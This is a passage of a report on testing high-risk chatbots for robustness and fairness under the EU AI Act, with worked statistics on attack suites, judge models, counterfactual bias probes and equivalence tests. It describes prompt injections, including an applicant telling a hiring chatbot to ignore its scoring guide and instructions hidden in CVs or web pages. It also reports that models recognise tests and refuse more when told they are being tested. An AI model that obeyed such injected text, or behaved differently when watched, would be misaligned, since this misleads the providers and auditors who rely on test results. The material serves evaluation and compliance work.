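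One study measured unreliability as the gap between the best and worst runs of the same conversation, and found that most of the drop in performance came from a wider gap. The same measure would suit a hiring chatbot. Its provider could write a fixed set of facts about one applicant, have software play that applicant in 20 interviews, and compare the results. An applicant who ranks third after one interview and fifteenth after another has a good reason to complain, even if the average is right. The provider would also need to check the simulated applicant, because the chatbot shouldn't be marked down when the software forgets to mention a degree.

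Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute these results to a breakdown in communication between the user and the model rather than a lack of ability. They reduce this breakdown with a mediator, a component that uses earlier conversations to turn vague messages into explicit instructions. This helps a provider looking for a fix, but it hardly changes the legal position. Article 15(4) covers errors that arise from interaction with people, so a misunderstanding counts. The mediator would be part of the AI system, so the provider should test the chatbot with it switched on.

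### Misleading documents

To test how a chatbot handles bad documents, the provider adds one to the retrieval corpus and changes nothing else. For a credit chatbot, this could be last year's table of interest rates. The provider then asks questions that the current table answers correctly, and a program checks which rate appears in the reply.

The result is easy to misread if the search failed to retrieve the planted table. In a test of 200 questions, the search might retrieve it for 120, and the chatbot might quote the old rate in 18 replies. That is 9% of all questions but 15% of those for which the search retrieved the table. The first figure describes the whole system, and the second shows what would happen if the search retrieved old documents more often. Irrelevant material should be tested in a similar way, because *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reports that it too can substantially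 lower performance.

Paul and Nandy describe a real case, though one without a planted document. The advisory chatbot's rate of made-up answers more than doubled while its company rebuilt the corpus. With 500 test questions, a rise of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Its cause is less certain, because the company also edited the prompt template, possibly in the same weeks. Testing the chatbot with the old corpus and the new template would have settled this.

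### Attack suites

An attack suite is a fixed list of hostile prompts, usually scored by the share that succeed. In Paul and Nandy's suite of 200 prompts, 8% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded. If all 200 prompts sought such advice, 16 succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 5% to 13%.

That interval describes attacks like those in the suite. It doesn't estimate the share of ordinary users who will receive prohibited advice, since most of them will never try to get it. It also doesn't cap a determined attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. But 16 of the prompts may always work while the other 184 never do. Repeating each attack would distinguish these cases, which call for different fixes.

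The overall score can also change when a test is repeated. The appendix to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3.5-9B obeyed injected instructions 57%, 46% and 47% of the time in three runs of the same test with different random seeds. A provider that ran the test once before and once after an update could mistake a ten-point drop due to chance for an improvement.

### Judging models

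People can read a few hundred answers carefully, but a provider that repeats thousands of prompts before every release will probably need a model to judge the answers. Before relying on that model, the provider should compare its marks with human ones. The percentage of agreement can be very misleading when failures are rare.

Suppose human raters pass 90% of a chatbot's answers and a judging model also passes 90%. If the model chose its 90% at random, the two would still agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

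**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If observed agreement is 85% and agreement expected by chance is 82%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The judge would be little better than chance at finding failures, which is the purpose of the test.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judging models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with them 85% of the time had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this difference, though Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to it, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa presumably includes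 them, so the judges probably did badly on the close cases.

Stronger judges did much better where a right answer existed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Weaker judges did not improve in this way, and the lowest kappa on JudgeBench was 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a provider can't choose a judge from one general ranking and has to check the judge on its own chatbot's answers.

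A judge can also be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly identical verdicts every time but favoured answers in one position. With Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders. They found almost no preference for longer answers, a common complaint about earlier judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself in 86% of repeated trials, but different judges agreed with one another in only 76%. A provider that changes its judge between two releases may therefore measure a change in robustness when none has occurred.

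Judging models agree least with human raters on writing with no obvious right answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judging model's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.58 for image generation, but at only 0.17 for an outreach task and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that judging models favour text they generated themselves, and cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings better than one large model. A hiring chatbot's provider should at least avoid using the same model to conduct the interviews and mark them.

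When failures are rare, even a fairly good judge can make more errors than there are real failures. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are really failures, and the judge catches 80% of these but wrongly fails 2% of good answers, it will report a failure rate of 2.8%. People can find the wrongly failed answers by rereading the few that the judge failed. Finding the failures it missed takes more work, because they are scattered among all the answers it passed.

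Robustness is somewhat easier to judge than quality, because it depends on the difference between two scores. If the judge is equally strict with the answers to clean and misspelt questions, much of its error cancels out. It may be stricter with one set if it also misreads the misspelt questions, but the provider can prevent this by showing it the clean question in both cases.

### How many prompts a claim requires

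If a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts, the probability of seeing no failure in 300 independent prompts is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A provider that sees no failure in 300 prompts can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If it sees one failure, it needs 473 prompts to make the same claim. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 prompts without a failure.

A failure rate of 1% may not be good enough, since it would mean about 30 failures in the hiring chatbot's 3,000 weekly interviews.

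The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the provider needs 373 prompts without a reported failure to support the 1% claim.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because ten rewordings of the same question are likely to succeed or fail together. If the results for any two wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, 30 questions in ten wordings each give about as much information as 55 independent prompts (300/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55). A test without failures would then only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. Extra repeats have the same weakness. They help find prompts that fail occasionally, but new prompts give more information about the chatbot's overall failure rate.

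The prompts must also represent the people the claim is about. For example, three hundred messages from native speakers can't support a claim about applicants who write in a second language, however well the chatbot answers them.

The McNemar test, which Garg and colleagues use, is a good way to compare results on clean and disturbed prompts. It counts only the prompts whose result changed. Suppose a provider tests 500 prompts, and misspelling turns 30 passes into failures and 12 failures into passes. If misspelling made no difference, the 42 changes would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time. The net loss is 18 prompts, or 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The provider can be confident that misspelling lowers the pass rate, but not that the loss is within a four-point tolerance.

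### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference. Twelve models read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and were asked whether each came from a test. The AUC, here the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

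A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and recognising one may not change its behaviour. Garg and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour by adding a short note before each request. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate rose compared with requests without a note.

| Note to the model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are logged to improve the service | 2.5 | 0.4 |
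| Answers are logged and a safety team reviews them | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| This conversation is a scored safety test | 13.8 | 3.9 |

The models were thus more cautious when told they were being tested, mostly where caution was appropriate. In the Indian languages, however, the share of harmless requests they refused rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. A hiring chatbot that recognises a test could therefore seem safer and less helpful than it is.

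Being told about a test is a stronger signal than suspecting one, and the evidence on whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one team that found little effect when open models' reasoning mentioned being tested, and another that found more refusals in the model Kimi K2.5. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that recognising a test and behaving differently are only weakly linked. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

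The danger is probably greater for attack suites than for misspelt incomes, because a model can become more cautious more easily than it can become better at reading. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A provider can also base its test prompts on real messages and compare the results with the logs after release. A large gap, whatever its cause, would be a reason to distrust the test.

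### Whether a jailbreak is an attack, a fault or misuse

If an applicant tells the hiring chatbot to ignore its scoring guide and rank her first, and it does, Article 15(5) covers this only if she counts among the "unauthorised third parties" it mentions. Whether she does is unclear, because she altered the output but the employer invited her to use the chatbot. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but do not discuss whether a chatbot's user can be a third party.

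The roles in the Act suggest that an applicant can count as an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15(5). The main duties fall on the provider and the deployer, and the applicant is neither, so she is a third party to both. She has permission to answer questions but not to change how the chatbot scores the answers, so an attempt to change the scoring is unauthorised even if her access is authorised. Article 15(5) also lists adversarial examples among the attacks to address, and any user can type one. A court could still read "unauthorised" as covering only people who have no permission to use the system, which would exclude the applicant.

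A recruiter who persuades the chatbot to guess applicants' religion is hardly a third party, because the employer is the deployer and acts through its staff. This case fits better under Article 9, which requires the provider to identify the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and reduce them to an acceptable level.

The same failure can happen by accident. An applicant might write his CV with an AI tool and leave in the line "Rewrite the text above to sound more confident". If the chatbot follows that line instead of assessing the CV, the failure is an error under Article 15(4), because nobody has attacked the chatbot. If he had hidden an instruction in the CV to get a better score, it would be a prompt injection under Article 15(5). The clearest case of a third party is an outsider who plants instructions on a web page that the chatbot later retrieves.

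Each classification calls for a different test.

| Classification | What the provider must achieve | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (Article 15(5)) | Protection appropriate to the circumstances and risks | Skilled testers who adapt and retry, with a check on whether the provider detects and stops them |
| Fault (Article 15(4)) | A system "as resilient as possible" | A random sample of ordinary messages, including accidental instructions |
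| Misuse (Article 9) | An acceptable remaining risk | An estimate of how many people would try, how many would succeed and what harm would follow |

An attack suite alone cannot supply the estimate in the last row. If 50,000 people use a chatbot in a year, 2% try to obtain prohibited advice and 8% of those succeed, there will be 80 successes. The interval of 5% to 13% gives a range of 50 to 130 successes, but only if users' attempts resemble those in the suite. The 2% figure has to come from another source, such as the logs of an earlier version.

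Nolte and colleagues read the robustness wording as slightly stricter than the cybersecurity wording, and suggest this is because a provider has more control over accidents than over attackers. Whether a jailbreak is classified as a robustness or a cybersecurity problem can also affect how the provider proves compliance, because the route through the Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity. A provider that relied on that route for deliberate jailbreaks would still have to test for accidental ones. It would also have to test for jailbreaks by its own users, even if they don't count as third parties, because Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse by anyone.

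## Can fairness be measured when a system writes text?

To measure a chatbot's fairness, a provider compares the answers that different people receive. Some of those answers ought to differ, as with financial advice for people of different ages, so the provider has to decide which differences are wrong as well as detect them. In a robustness test, by contrast, the provider compares answers before and after a disturbance such as a spelling mistake, and usually wants them to stay the same.

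In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) discuss this problem for banks and insurers. They work for the ACPR, which supervises both in France, but the paper does not state the ACPR's official position. They point out that the usual fairness measures assume an observable outcome, such as a default, and a decision that can be compared between groups. Generated text usually provides neither, but a chatbot may be part of a process that provides both.

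### Chatbots that feed a decision

A hiring chatbot's interview ends with the applicant either shortlisted or not. For such cases, Chhun and colleagues recommend applying the usual group fairness measures to the whole process and treating the language model as one step in it. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the chatbot shortlists 180 of the 600 in group A (30%) and 88 of the 400 in group B (22%). The provider can calculate this gap of eight percentage points without reading the interviews. It needs the transcripts only to find the cause, which might be that the chatbot asks group B fewer follow-up questions.

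The bank learns which borrowers repay, but an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and its opinion of the people it hired may be biased. The provider can therefore compare shortlisting rates, but it cannot easily compare how often the chatbot rejects good applicants from each group. It could ask experienced recruiters to rate a sample of interviews without seeing the names, or invent pairs of applicants with identical qualifications, so that qualifications cannot explain any difference in the results.

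### Chatbots that only advise

If a chatbot gives advice and nobody else makes a decision, the provider has no shortlist of candidates to count. Chhun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of harm that generative systems can cause, and only the last involves a decision. The examples in the table are invented.

| Harm | Example in a bank's chatbot | What the provider can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | It suggests savings accounts to women and share funds to men | Products suggested, by the user's apparent sex |
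| Unequal quality | It gives incomplete answers to customers who write poor French | Share of complete and correct answers, by command of the language |
| Loss of diversity | It assumes that every customer has a salary and a partner | Whether the advice suits invented customers in different situations |
| Unequal allocation | Its summary of a loan application leads an officer to refuse the loan | Final decisions, by group |

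Unequal quality is the easiest of the first three to measure, because the provider can check each answer against a list of requirements, as in a robustness test. Stereotyping is harder to measure, because each answer may be reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only when the provider compares many answers.

A test that compares groups can miss a loss of diversity. If the chatbot gives everyone advice designed for a couple with two salaries, all groups receive the same answer, but it is bad advice for a single parent. Equal answers are not evidence that the advice suits the person, so the provider has to judge that too.

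### How a counterfactual probe works

A counterfactual probe is a set of prompts that differ only in a personal attribute. Paul and Nandy use such probes for their eight text features and credit the approach to BOLD and HolisticBias, two collections of prompts for measuring bias in free text.

BOLD, which Dhamala and colleagues released in 2021, contains the beginnings of 23,679 English sentences from Wikipedia about people's professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A language model completes the sentences, and software scores the results for features such as sentiment and toxicity. Wikipedia's sentences about two groups differ in more than the group they mention, so the prompts are not strictly counterfactual. HolisticBias, which Smith and colleagues released in 2022, comes closer to a counterfactual test because it inserts nearly 600 terms for people's traits, such as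 a disability or a nationality, into fixed sentence templates.

A provider could test an advisory chatbot in the following steps:

1. Collect requests from real messages, for example "I have €10,000 that I won't need for ten years. What should I do with it?"
2. Write versions of each request that differ only in a sign of the user's group, such as a name.
3. Send every version in a new conversation, and send each one more than once.
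4. Record something that matters to the user, such as the product the chatbot recommends.
5. Compare the difference between versions with the difference between repeats of the same version.
6. Compare what remains with a tolerance fixed before the test.

In the fifth step, the provider should count the direction of the changes as well as their number, because it can miss a bias if it counts only the number. Suppose the provider sends 200 questions signed "Lukas Müller", and the chatbot recommends either a share fund or a savings account each time. When the provider sends the same 200 questions again, the recommendation changes in 24 cases (12%), 12 in each direction. When the provider changes the name to "Emre Yılmaz", the recommendation changes in 30 cases (15%), which is only slightly more. But 25 of those 30 changes are from the fund to the savings account, and only five are the other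 way. The chatbot has recommended the fund to Yılmaz 20 fewer times, a gap of ten percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Probes also let a provider test for ethnic bias without knowing any customer's origin, because users such as Lukas Müller and Emre Yılmaz are invented. A bank that compares real borrowers by ethnic origin must process sensitive data and meet the conditions of Article 4a. Invented users also make it easier to test combinations of attributes, such as older women with foreign-sounding names. In live data these combined groups may be too small to compare, but a provider can invent as many users as it needs. Chhun and colleagues recommend testing such combinations, but found in workshops with banks and insurers that analyses almost always covered one attribute at a time.

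### Choosing the sign of a group

Users seldom tell a chatbot which group they belong to. According to Chhun and colleagues, disparities may instead come from implicit clues such as the user's language and register or the context of the request. A test prompt that begins "I am a 64-year-old Turkish woman" is easy to write, but few customers begin that way, and a capable model may recognise it as a test.

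A name is more natural but less precise, because it can suggest a person's age and social class as well as ethnic origin. The provider should use many names for each group, so that the result does not depend on the associations of any one name. With dialect, the cause of a worse answer is harder to identify. A message in Bavarian differs from one in standard German in nearly every word, so a worse answer may be due to misunderstanding rather than prejudice. The customer is worse off in both cases, but the provider needs to know the cause to fix the fault. It can ask the chatbot to restate the request in standard German and check whether the restatement is accurate.

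### How the answers are compared

Paul and Nandy compare the numerical features with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher. They use the chi-squared test for categorical features. Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not differ. Testing eight features gives eight chances of a false alarm, so they apply the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with one eighth of the declared significance level, the next with one seventh, and so on.

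The Kruskal–Wallis test is poorly suited to counterfactual probes because it treats all the answers as unrelated, whereas a probe produces a set of answers to each question. A test that compares answers within each set can usually detect smaller differences.

Paul and Nandy also do not report how they divided their 500 queries to the advisory chatbot among the four attributes they varied. An even split would give 125 queries per attribute and, with five age bands, 25 per band. Five of the eight features passed, but with groups of that size, the chatbot could still have treated people quite differently on some of those five.

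### Tests on hiring and salary advice

Research on other language models suggests that the result of a fairness test depends heavily on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job candidates to interview, and varied the candidates' apparent race and sex. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested could remove the bias, stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

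When the models were biased, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. A provider that tests only whether its chatbot disadvantages women would have missed the bias against men, although EU law protects men from sex discrimination too. The models also became biased when the only clue was the college a candidate had attended, so deleting names from CVs is not enough to prevent bias. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so reading a chatbot's explanations is not enough to detect one.

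The choice of task affects measured bias as much as the setting does. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues gave language models different user personas. The persona made almost no difference to the models' scores on exam questions. The models showed more bias when they graded the user's answers, and pronounced bias when they advised the user on what salary to ask for. In one example, OpenAI's o3 suggested $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man with the same profile.

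A developer could publish the exam result and truthfully report that its model showed negligible bias. The salary example also shows a weakness in the eight text features. One feature is the number of explicit figures in an answer, and each salary answer could contain exactly one. The important difference is the figure's value, which a program can easily extract and compare, but only if someone has thought to look for it.

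### Dialects and EU languages

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on sentences in seven regional dialects, including Alemannic and Bavarian, and their standard German equivalents. The models had to match the writers with adjectives and make decisions about them. All the models associated dialect speakers with more negative traits, and the same bias affected their decisions.

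Explicitly calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than writing in dialect did. Bui and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work, in which models showed little bias when a prompt named the group. A provider therefore cannot assume that either kind of test will reveal more bias, and should use both. The explicit test is also realistic for a hiring chatbot in southern Germany, where an applicant may well list a dialect among her languages.

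Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) used *EuroGEST*, a set of test sentences in English and 29 other European languages, to test 24 multilingual models for 16 gender stereotypes. In every language, the models most strongly associated women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. The stereotypes were stronger in larger models, and training a model to follow instructions did not consistently weaken them.

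The association of men with leadership is a concern for a chatbot that ranks applicants for management jobs. But EuroGEST measures which wording a model gives a higher probability, and a model can favor a stereotyped wording without favoring men when it interviews applicants. The study gives a provider good reason to test every language it offers, but it can't show how the finished chatbot will behave.

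### Whether bias benchmarks predict behaviour in use

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined this gap in *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Towards RUTEd Evaluation*. They adapted three standard measures of gender and occupation bias, which use short artificial prompts, to longer and more realistic tasks. The models had to write bedtime stories, descriptions of invented users and exercises for people learning English. If the standard measures were useful for choosing a model, the models that did best on them should also have written the least biased text on these tasks.

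Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between the standard bias measures and the realistic ones. The model with the least bias on the standard measures was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to have the least bias on the realistic ones. The realistic tasks didn't reliably agree with one another either, so a test on bedtime stories would be a poor substitute for a test on job interviews.

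This is a problem for providers who hope to rely on a developer's results. The comparison did not include BBQ, the benchmark that supplies nearly all the bias questions in developers' usual tests, so BBQ might predict behaviour better. But BBQ also uses short artificial questions, and a provider would need evidence that BBQ scores predict how its own product behaves.

Testers can also examine how the model encodes concepts, which Chhun and colleagues describe as a "representational" layer of assessment. For example, a tester can train a simple program to guess a user's gender from the numbers the model calculates internally. If the program succeeds, the model has represented gender somewhere, even if its answers look neutral. Such testing requires access to the model's internals, which a provider that rents the model usually lacks.

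Testing a model's internal representations can reveal biases that appear only in unusual situations. Chhun and colleagues argue that training after the initial phase mostly changes how a model expresses itself, and that biases can reappear with long, indirect or multilingual questions. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this argument well, since the bias returned when the prompts became realistic. They also reduced it by neutralising the model's internal representation of race and gender. However, a model may represent gender merely because it needs to choose between "he" and "she". Chhun and colleagues accept that internal tests do not show whether a bias has concrete effects, and recommend combining them with tests of the model's answers and of any later decision.

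They are sceptical about using a language model to judge bias. It may share the biases of the chatbot it assesses, and in their view, deciding whether something is discriminatory requires a judgement of context that cannot be fully automated. This objection is weaker for extracting a salary figure or identifying the recommended product, which a model can reasonably do, than for deciding whether one answer was more respectful than another.

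### What the draft standard on bias requires

The draft European standard prEN 18283 covers how providers should manage bias. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main steps. The provider identifies the groups at risk, chooses and justifies a measure for each risk, and sets its error tolerances before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

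The list of groups starts from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others. It also includes language and property, which matter particularly for chatbots. Users reveal their language by writing to a chatbot, but may never reveal their religion. Including property would mean analysing differences in how a chatbot treats rich and poor customers, such as the extra caution that a good adviser might show someone with few savings. The provider would have to consider that difference, but would not have to eliminate it.

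Requiring a measure for each risk suits chatbots better than prescribing one measure for all of them. For the hiring chatbot, the provider could use the shortlisting rate to measure the risk of unfair rejection, and the number of follow-up questions to measure the risk of a worse interview. For the advisory chatbot, it could use the recommended product as the measure. According to the draft, a system cannot optimise all the usual fairness measures at once, as the bank found with its credit score.

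Fixing the tolerances beforehand stops a provider from measuring an eight-point gap and then declaring ten points acceptable so that it passes. The existing specification on treating bias, TS 12791, also places acceptance criteria in the earliest phase of a system's life, according to its table of contents (ISO/IEC, 2024), but it covers only classification and regression. Under either rule, a provider can still set a generous tolerance at the start.

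The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The hiring chatbot's shortlist is output, so the provider must test it. Whether recruiters then invite the people on the shortlist is an outcome, so testing it is only recommended. The required tests miss more when a chatbot gives advice. If women follow cautious advice more often than men do, identical answers could leave women with lower savings, and the provider would not have to test for this.

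It is also unclear whose idea of bias counts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) described the draft as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. The scope DIN now gives "includes" bias that they do not want, which may be broader. On the narrower reading, if a provider specified that its chatbot should recommend savings accounts to women, the resulting difference would be intended and therefore outside the standard.

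That would not make the difference lawful, because discrimination that EU law prohibits is still prohibited when a provider writes it into a specification. Whichever reading is right, a provider would be unwise to treat its own specification as a defence.

### Why the burden of proof matters

Napolitano reports that under the draft, a system must be shown to be acceptable rather than presumed so. This affects which statistical test the provider should use.

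Suppose a provider sends its advisory chatbot 50 questions from invented users in each of two groups. The chatbot refuses to answer five questions from group A (10%) and ten from group B (20%). If the groups really had the same refusal rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the difference is not statistically significant. The chatbot therefore passes under Paul and Nandy's rule, even though it refused group B twice as often.

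If the provider sends 500 questions per group and the refusal rates stay the same, the chatbot refuses 50 questions from one group and 100 from the other. The p-value is now about 0.00001, so the chatbot fails. Its behaviour has not changed, but the provider has collected enough data to detect the problem, and would have passed if it had asked fewer questions.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so the provider must show that any difference is acceptably small. The provider first decides how large a difference it will accept, for example five percentage points in either direction. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and the chatbot passes only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. This limits the risk of passing a chatbot whose true difference is outside the tolerance to about 5%.

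| Refusals, group A and group B | Measured gap | 90% interval, in points | "No significant difference" rule | Equivalence test, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 and 10 of 50 | 10 points | −1.6 to 21.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 50 of 500 and 100 of 500 | 10 points | 6.3 to 13.7 | Fail | Fail |
| 5 of 50 and 5 of 50 | 0 points | −9.9 to 9.9 | Pass | Fail |
| 500 of 5,000 and 600 of 5,000 | 2 points | 1.0 to 3.0 | Fail | Pass |

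Both tests with a ten-point gap fail, but only the larger one gives good evidence that the chatbot exceeds the five-point tolerance. With 500 questions per group, the whole interval is above five points, so the provider should fix the chatbot. With 50, the true gap could be almost nothing or more than 20 points, so the test is too small to show whether the chatbot is fair.

In the last two rows, a provider that asks 50 questions per group can't pass the equivalence test even with identical results, while one that asks 5,000 can pass despite a small gap. The "no significant difference" rule would reject that gap simply because the provider measured it precisely. A provider is therefore safest with a small test under that rule, but has a reason to run a large one under an equivalence test. If the final standard puts the burden on the provider, as Napolitano describes, a rule like Paul and Nandy's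 would not satisfy it.

### How many prompts the provider needs

The equivalence test requires a large sample. If the chatbot refuses 10% of questions from both groups, the provider needs about 620 questions per group for an 80% chance of passing with a five-percentage-point tolerance. If the true refusal rates are 10% and 12%, the provider needs about 1,340 per group, because the true gap is closer to the tolerance.

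The provider can reduce these numbers by using counterfactual pairs, which means sending the same questions for both groups and comparing the answers pair by pair, instead of treating the two groups' questions as unrelated, as the calculations above do. If only 6% of pairs have different results and those differences go equally in both directions, about 210 pairs are enough. A chatbot whose answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next will have more mismatched pairs and need a larger test.

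Each additional group makes a chatbot less likely to pass every comparison. If a provider compares ten groups with a reference group, a completely fair chatbot with an 80% chance of passing each comparison will pass all ten only about 11% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Raising that to 80% would require roughly 1,100 questions per group. Software can send these in an afternoon, but a small company may struggle to write enough realistic questions.

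The provider may also have to report inconclusive comparisons. Chhun and colleagues recommend a confidence interval for every measure and, wherever a test finds no significant difference, an estimate of the smallest difference it could have detected. If the chatbot refuses 10% of one group's questions, the smallest gap a test with 80% power could detect is about 22 percentage points with 50 questions per group, and about six with 500. An authority that saw the 22-point figure reported beside "no significant difference" would know that the test could easily have missed a large gap. Chhun and colleagues also warn against the common rule of thumb that 30 people per group are enough.

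### Setting the tolerance

A better statistical test does not determine how large a difference between groups the provider should tolerate. Chhun and colleagues find no universal, scientifically grounded threshold in the research, and reject applying the US four-fifths rule mechanically. In their example, consumer credit with an approval rate of about 95%, differences between groups would hardly ever exceed 20%. The same problem applies to most chatbots. If a chatbot answers 98% of group A's questions and 80% of group B's, the ratio is 0.82, which passes the rule's 0.8 threshold even though the chatbot refuses group B ten times as often.

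The provider should choose the tolerance based on how a difference affects the user. A five-point gap in how often the chatbot adds a disclaimer may be harmless, while the same gap in shortlisting could mean that 50 people in every 1,000 miss out on an interview. The provider can defend its tolerance more easily if it explains the harm it considered, and the draft's requirement to justify a measure for each risk should encourage this.

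A tolerance only sets how much undetected difference is acceptable after a reasonable search. It does not permit discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive, treating one person worse because of ethnic origin is direct discrimination, however small the gap between the groups' averages. If the provider finds that the chatbot refuses certain questions whenever the user has a Turkish name, the provider must fix this even if the overall gap is one point.

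### When different answers are right

European case law defines discrimination as treating people in relevantly similar situations differently without an objective and reasonable justification. Chhun and colleagues conclude that a bank may lawfully distinguish between customers by demonstrable economic factors, such as income, financial stability or debt, but not directly or indirectly by protected characteristics. A chatbot may therefore give more cautious advice to a customer with high debts, as long as the debts are the reason for the caution.

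How much room the provider has depends on the attribute. The table applies Chhun and colleagues' account of financial services to a chatbot.

| Attribute | Position in financial services | Consequence for a chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Protected, but often objectively linked to income and the time available to repay or invest | Different advice is often justifiable |
| Sex | Direct differences are prohibited in principle | The same facts should lead to the same advice |
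| Place of residence | Not protected itself, but can stand in for ethnic origin or social status | A difference needs a specific justification |
| Health | Sensitive data that some insurers may use under strict conditions | Advice should ignore it outside those uses |

A provider can use probes to check whether a chatbot's advice depends on a user's age or on a legitimate reason associated with age. Suppose the chatbot recommends share funds less often to a 64-year-old than to a 25-year-old. The provider adds the same facts to both messages: the user has €10,000, a secure income and no need for the money for 15 years. If the difference disappears, the chatbot was using age to guess how long the user could invest. If it remains, age itself is affecting the advice, and the provider needs to find another justification or fix the chatbot.

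A chatbot can often ask instead of guessing. If it asks every customer when they will need the money, it does not have to infer this from their age, and it is likely to give better advice to a 64-year-old who is investing for a grandchild. For many advisory chatbots, asking would be a more useful correction than trying to give all answers the same tone. It also suits providers that cannot change the model and have no numerical score whose cut-off they could adjust.

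Relevance is a more difficult defence. Napolitano describes a test by the campaign group Global Witness, in which Facebook's algorithm showed French job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics 6% of the time. The advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta argued that the algorithm was only meant to reach interested people, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The French equality regulator nevertheless found discrimination in October 2025, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had that February.

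The provider of a career chatbot that suggests nursing to women and engineering to men could make Meta's argument too, but these decisions suggest that it would not be enough. The provider would be in a stronger position if the chatbot relied on what a particular user has said about her interests rather than on what other women have tended to choose. Equality bodies elsewhere may well bring similar cases over chatbots. Their European network, Equinet, has already published a handbook for them, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024).

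A chatbot's caution can help or harm customers. Chhun and colleagues observe that customer protection rules in banking and insurance often protect people by restricting lending or sales to them, while the AI Act focuses more on the risk of excluding them. A chatbot that warns low-income customers against borrowing may save some from debts they cannot repay and keep others from a loan they could easily afford. Counting warnings cannot distinguish these outcomes, so the provider would have to test the chatbot with invented customers on the same low income and check whether it warns those who cannot afford the loan and not those who can.

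## What the technical documentation must contain and who holds the information

Testing a chatbot on invented customers helps its provider legally only if the provider can later show an authority what it tested. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on robustness and bias. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

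### What Annex IV asks for

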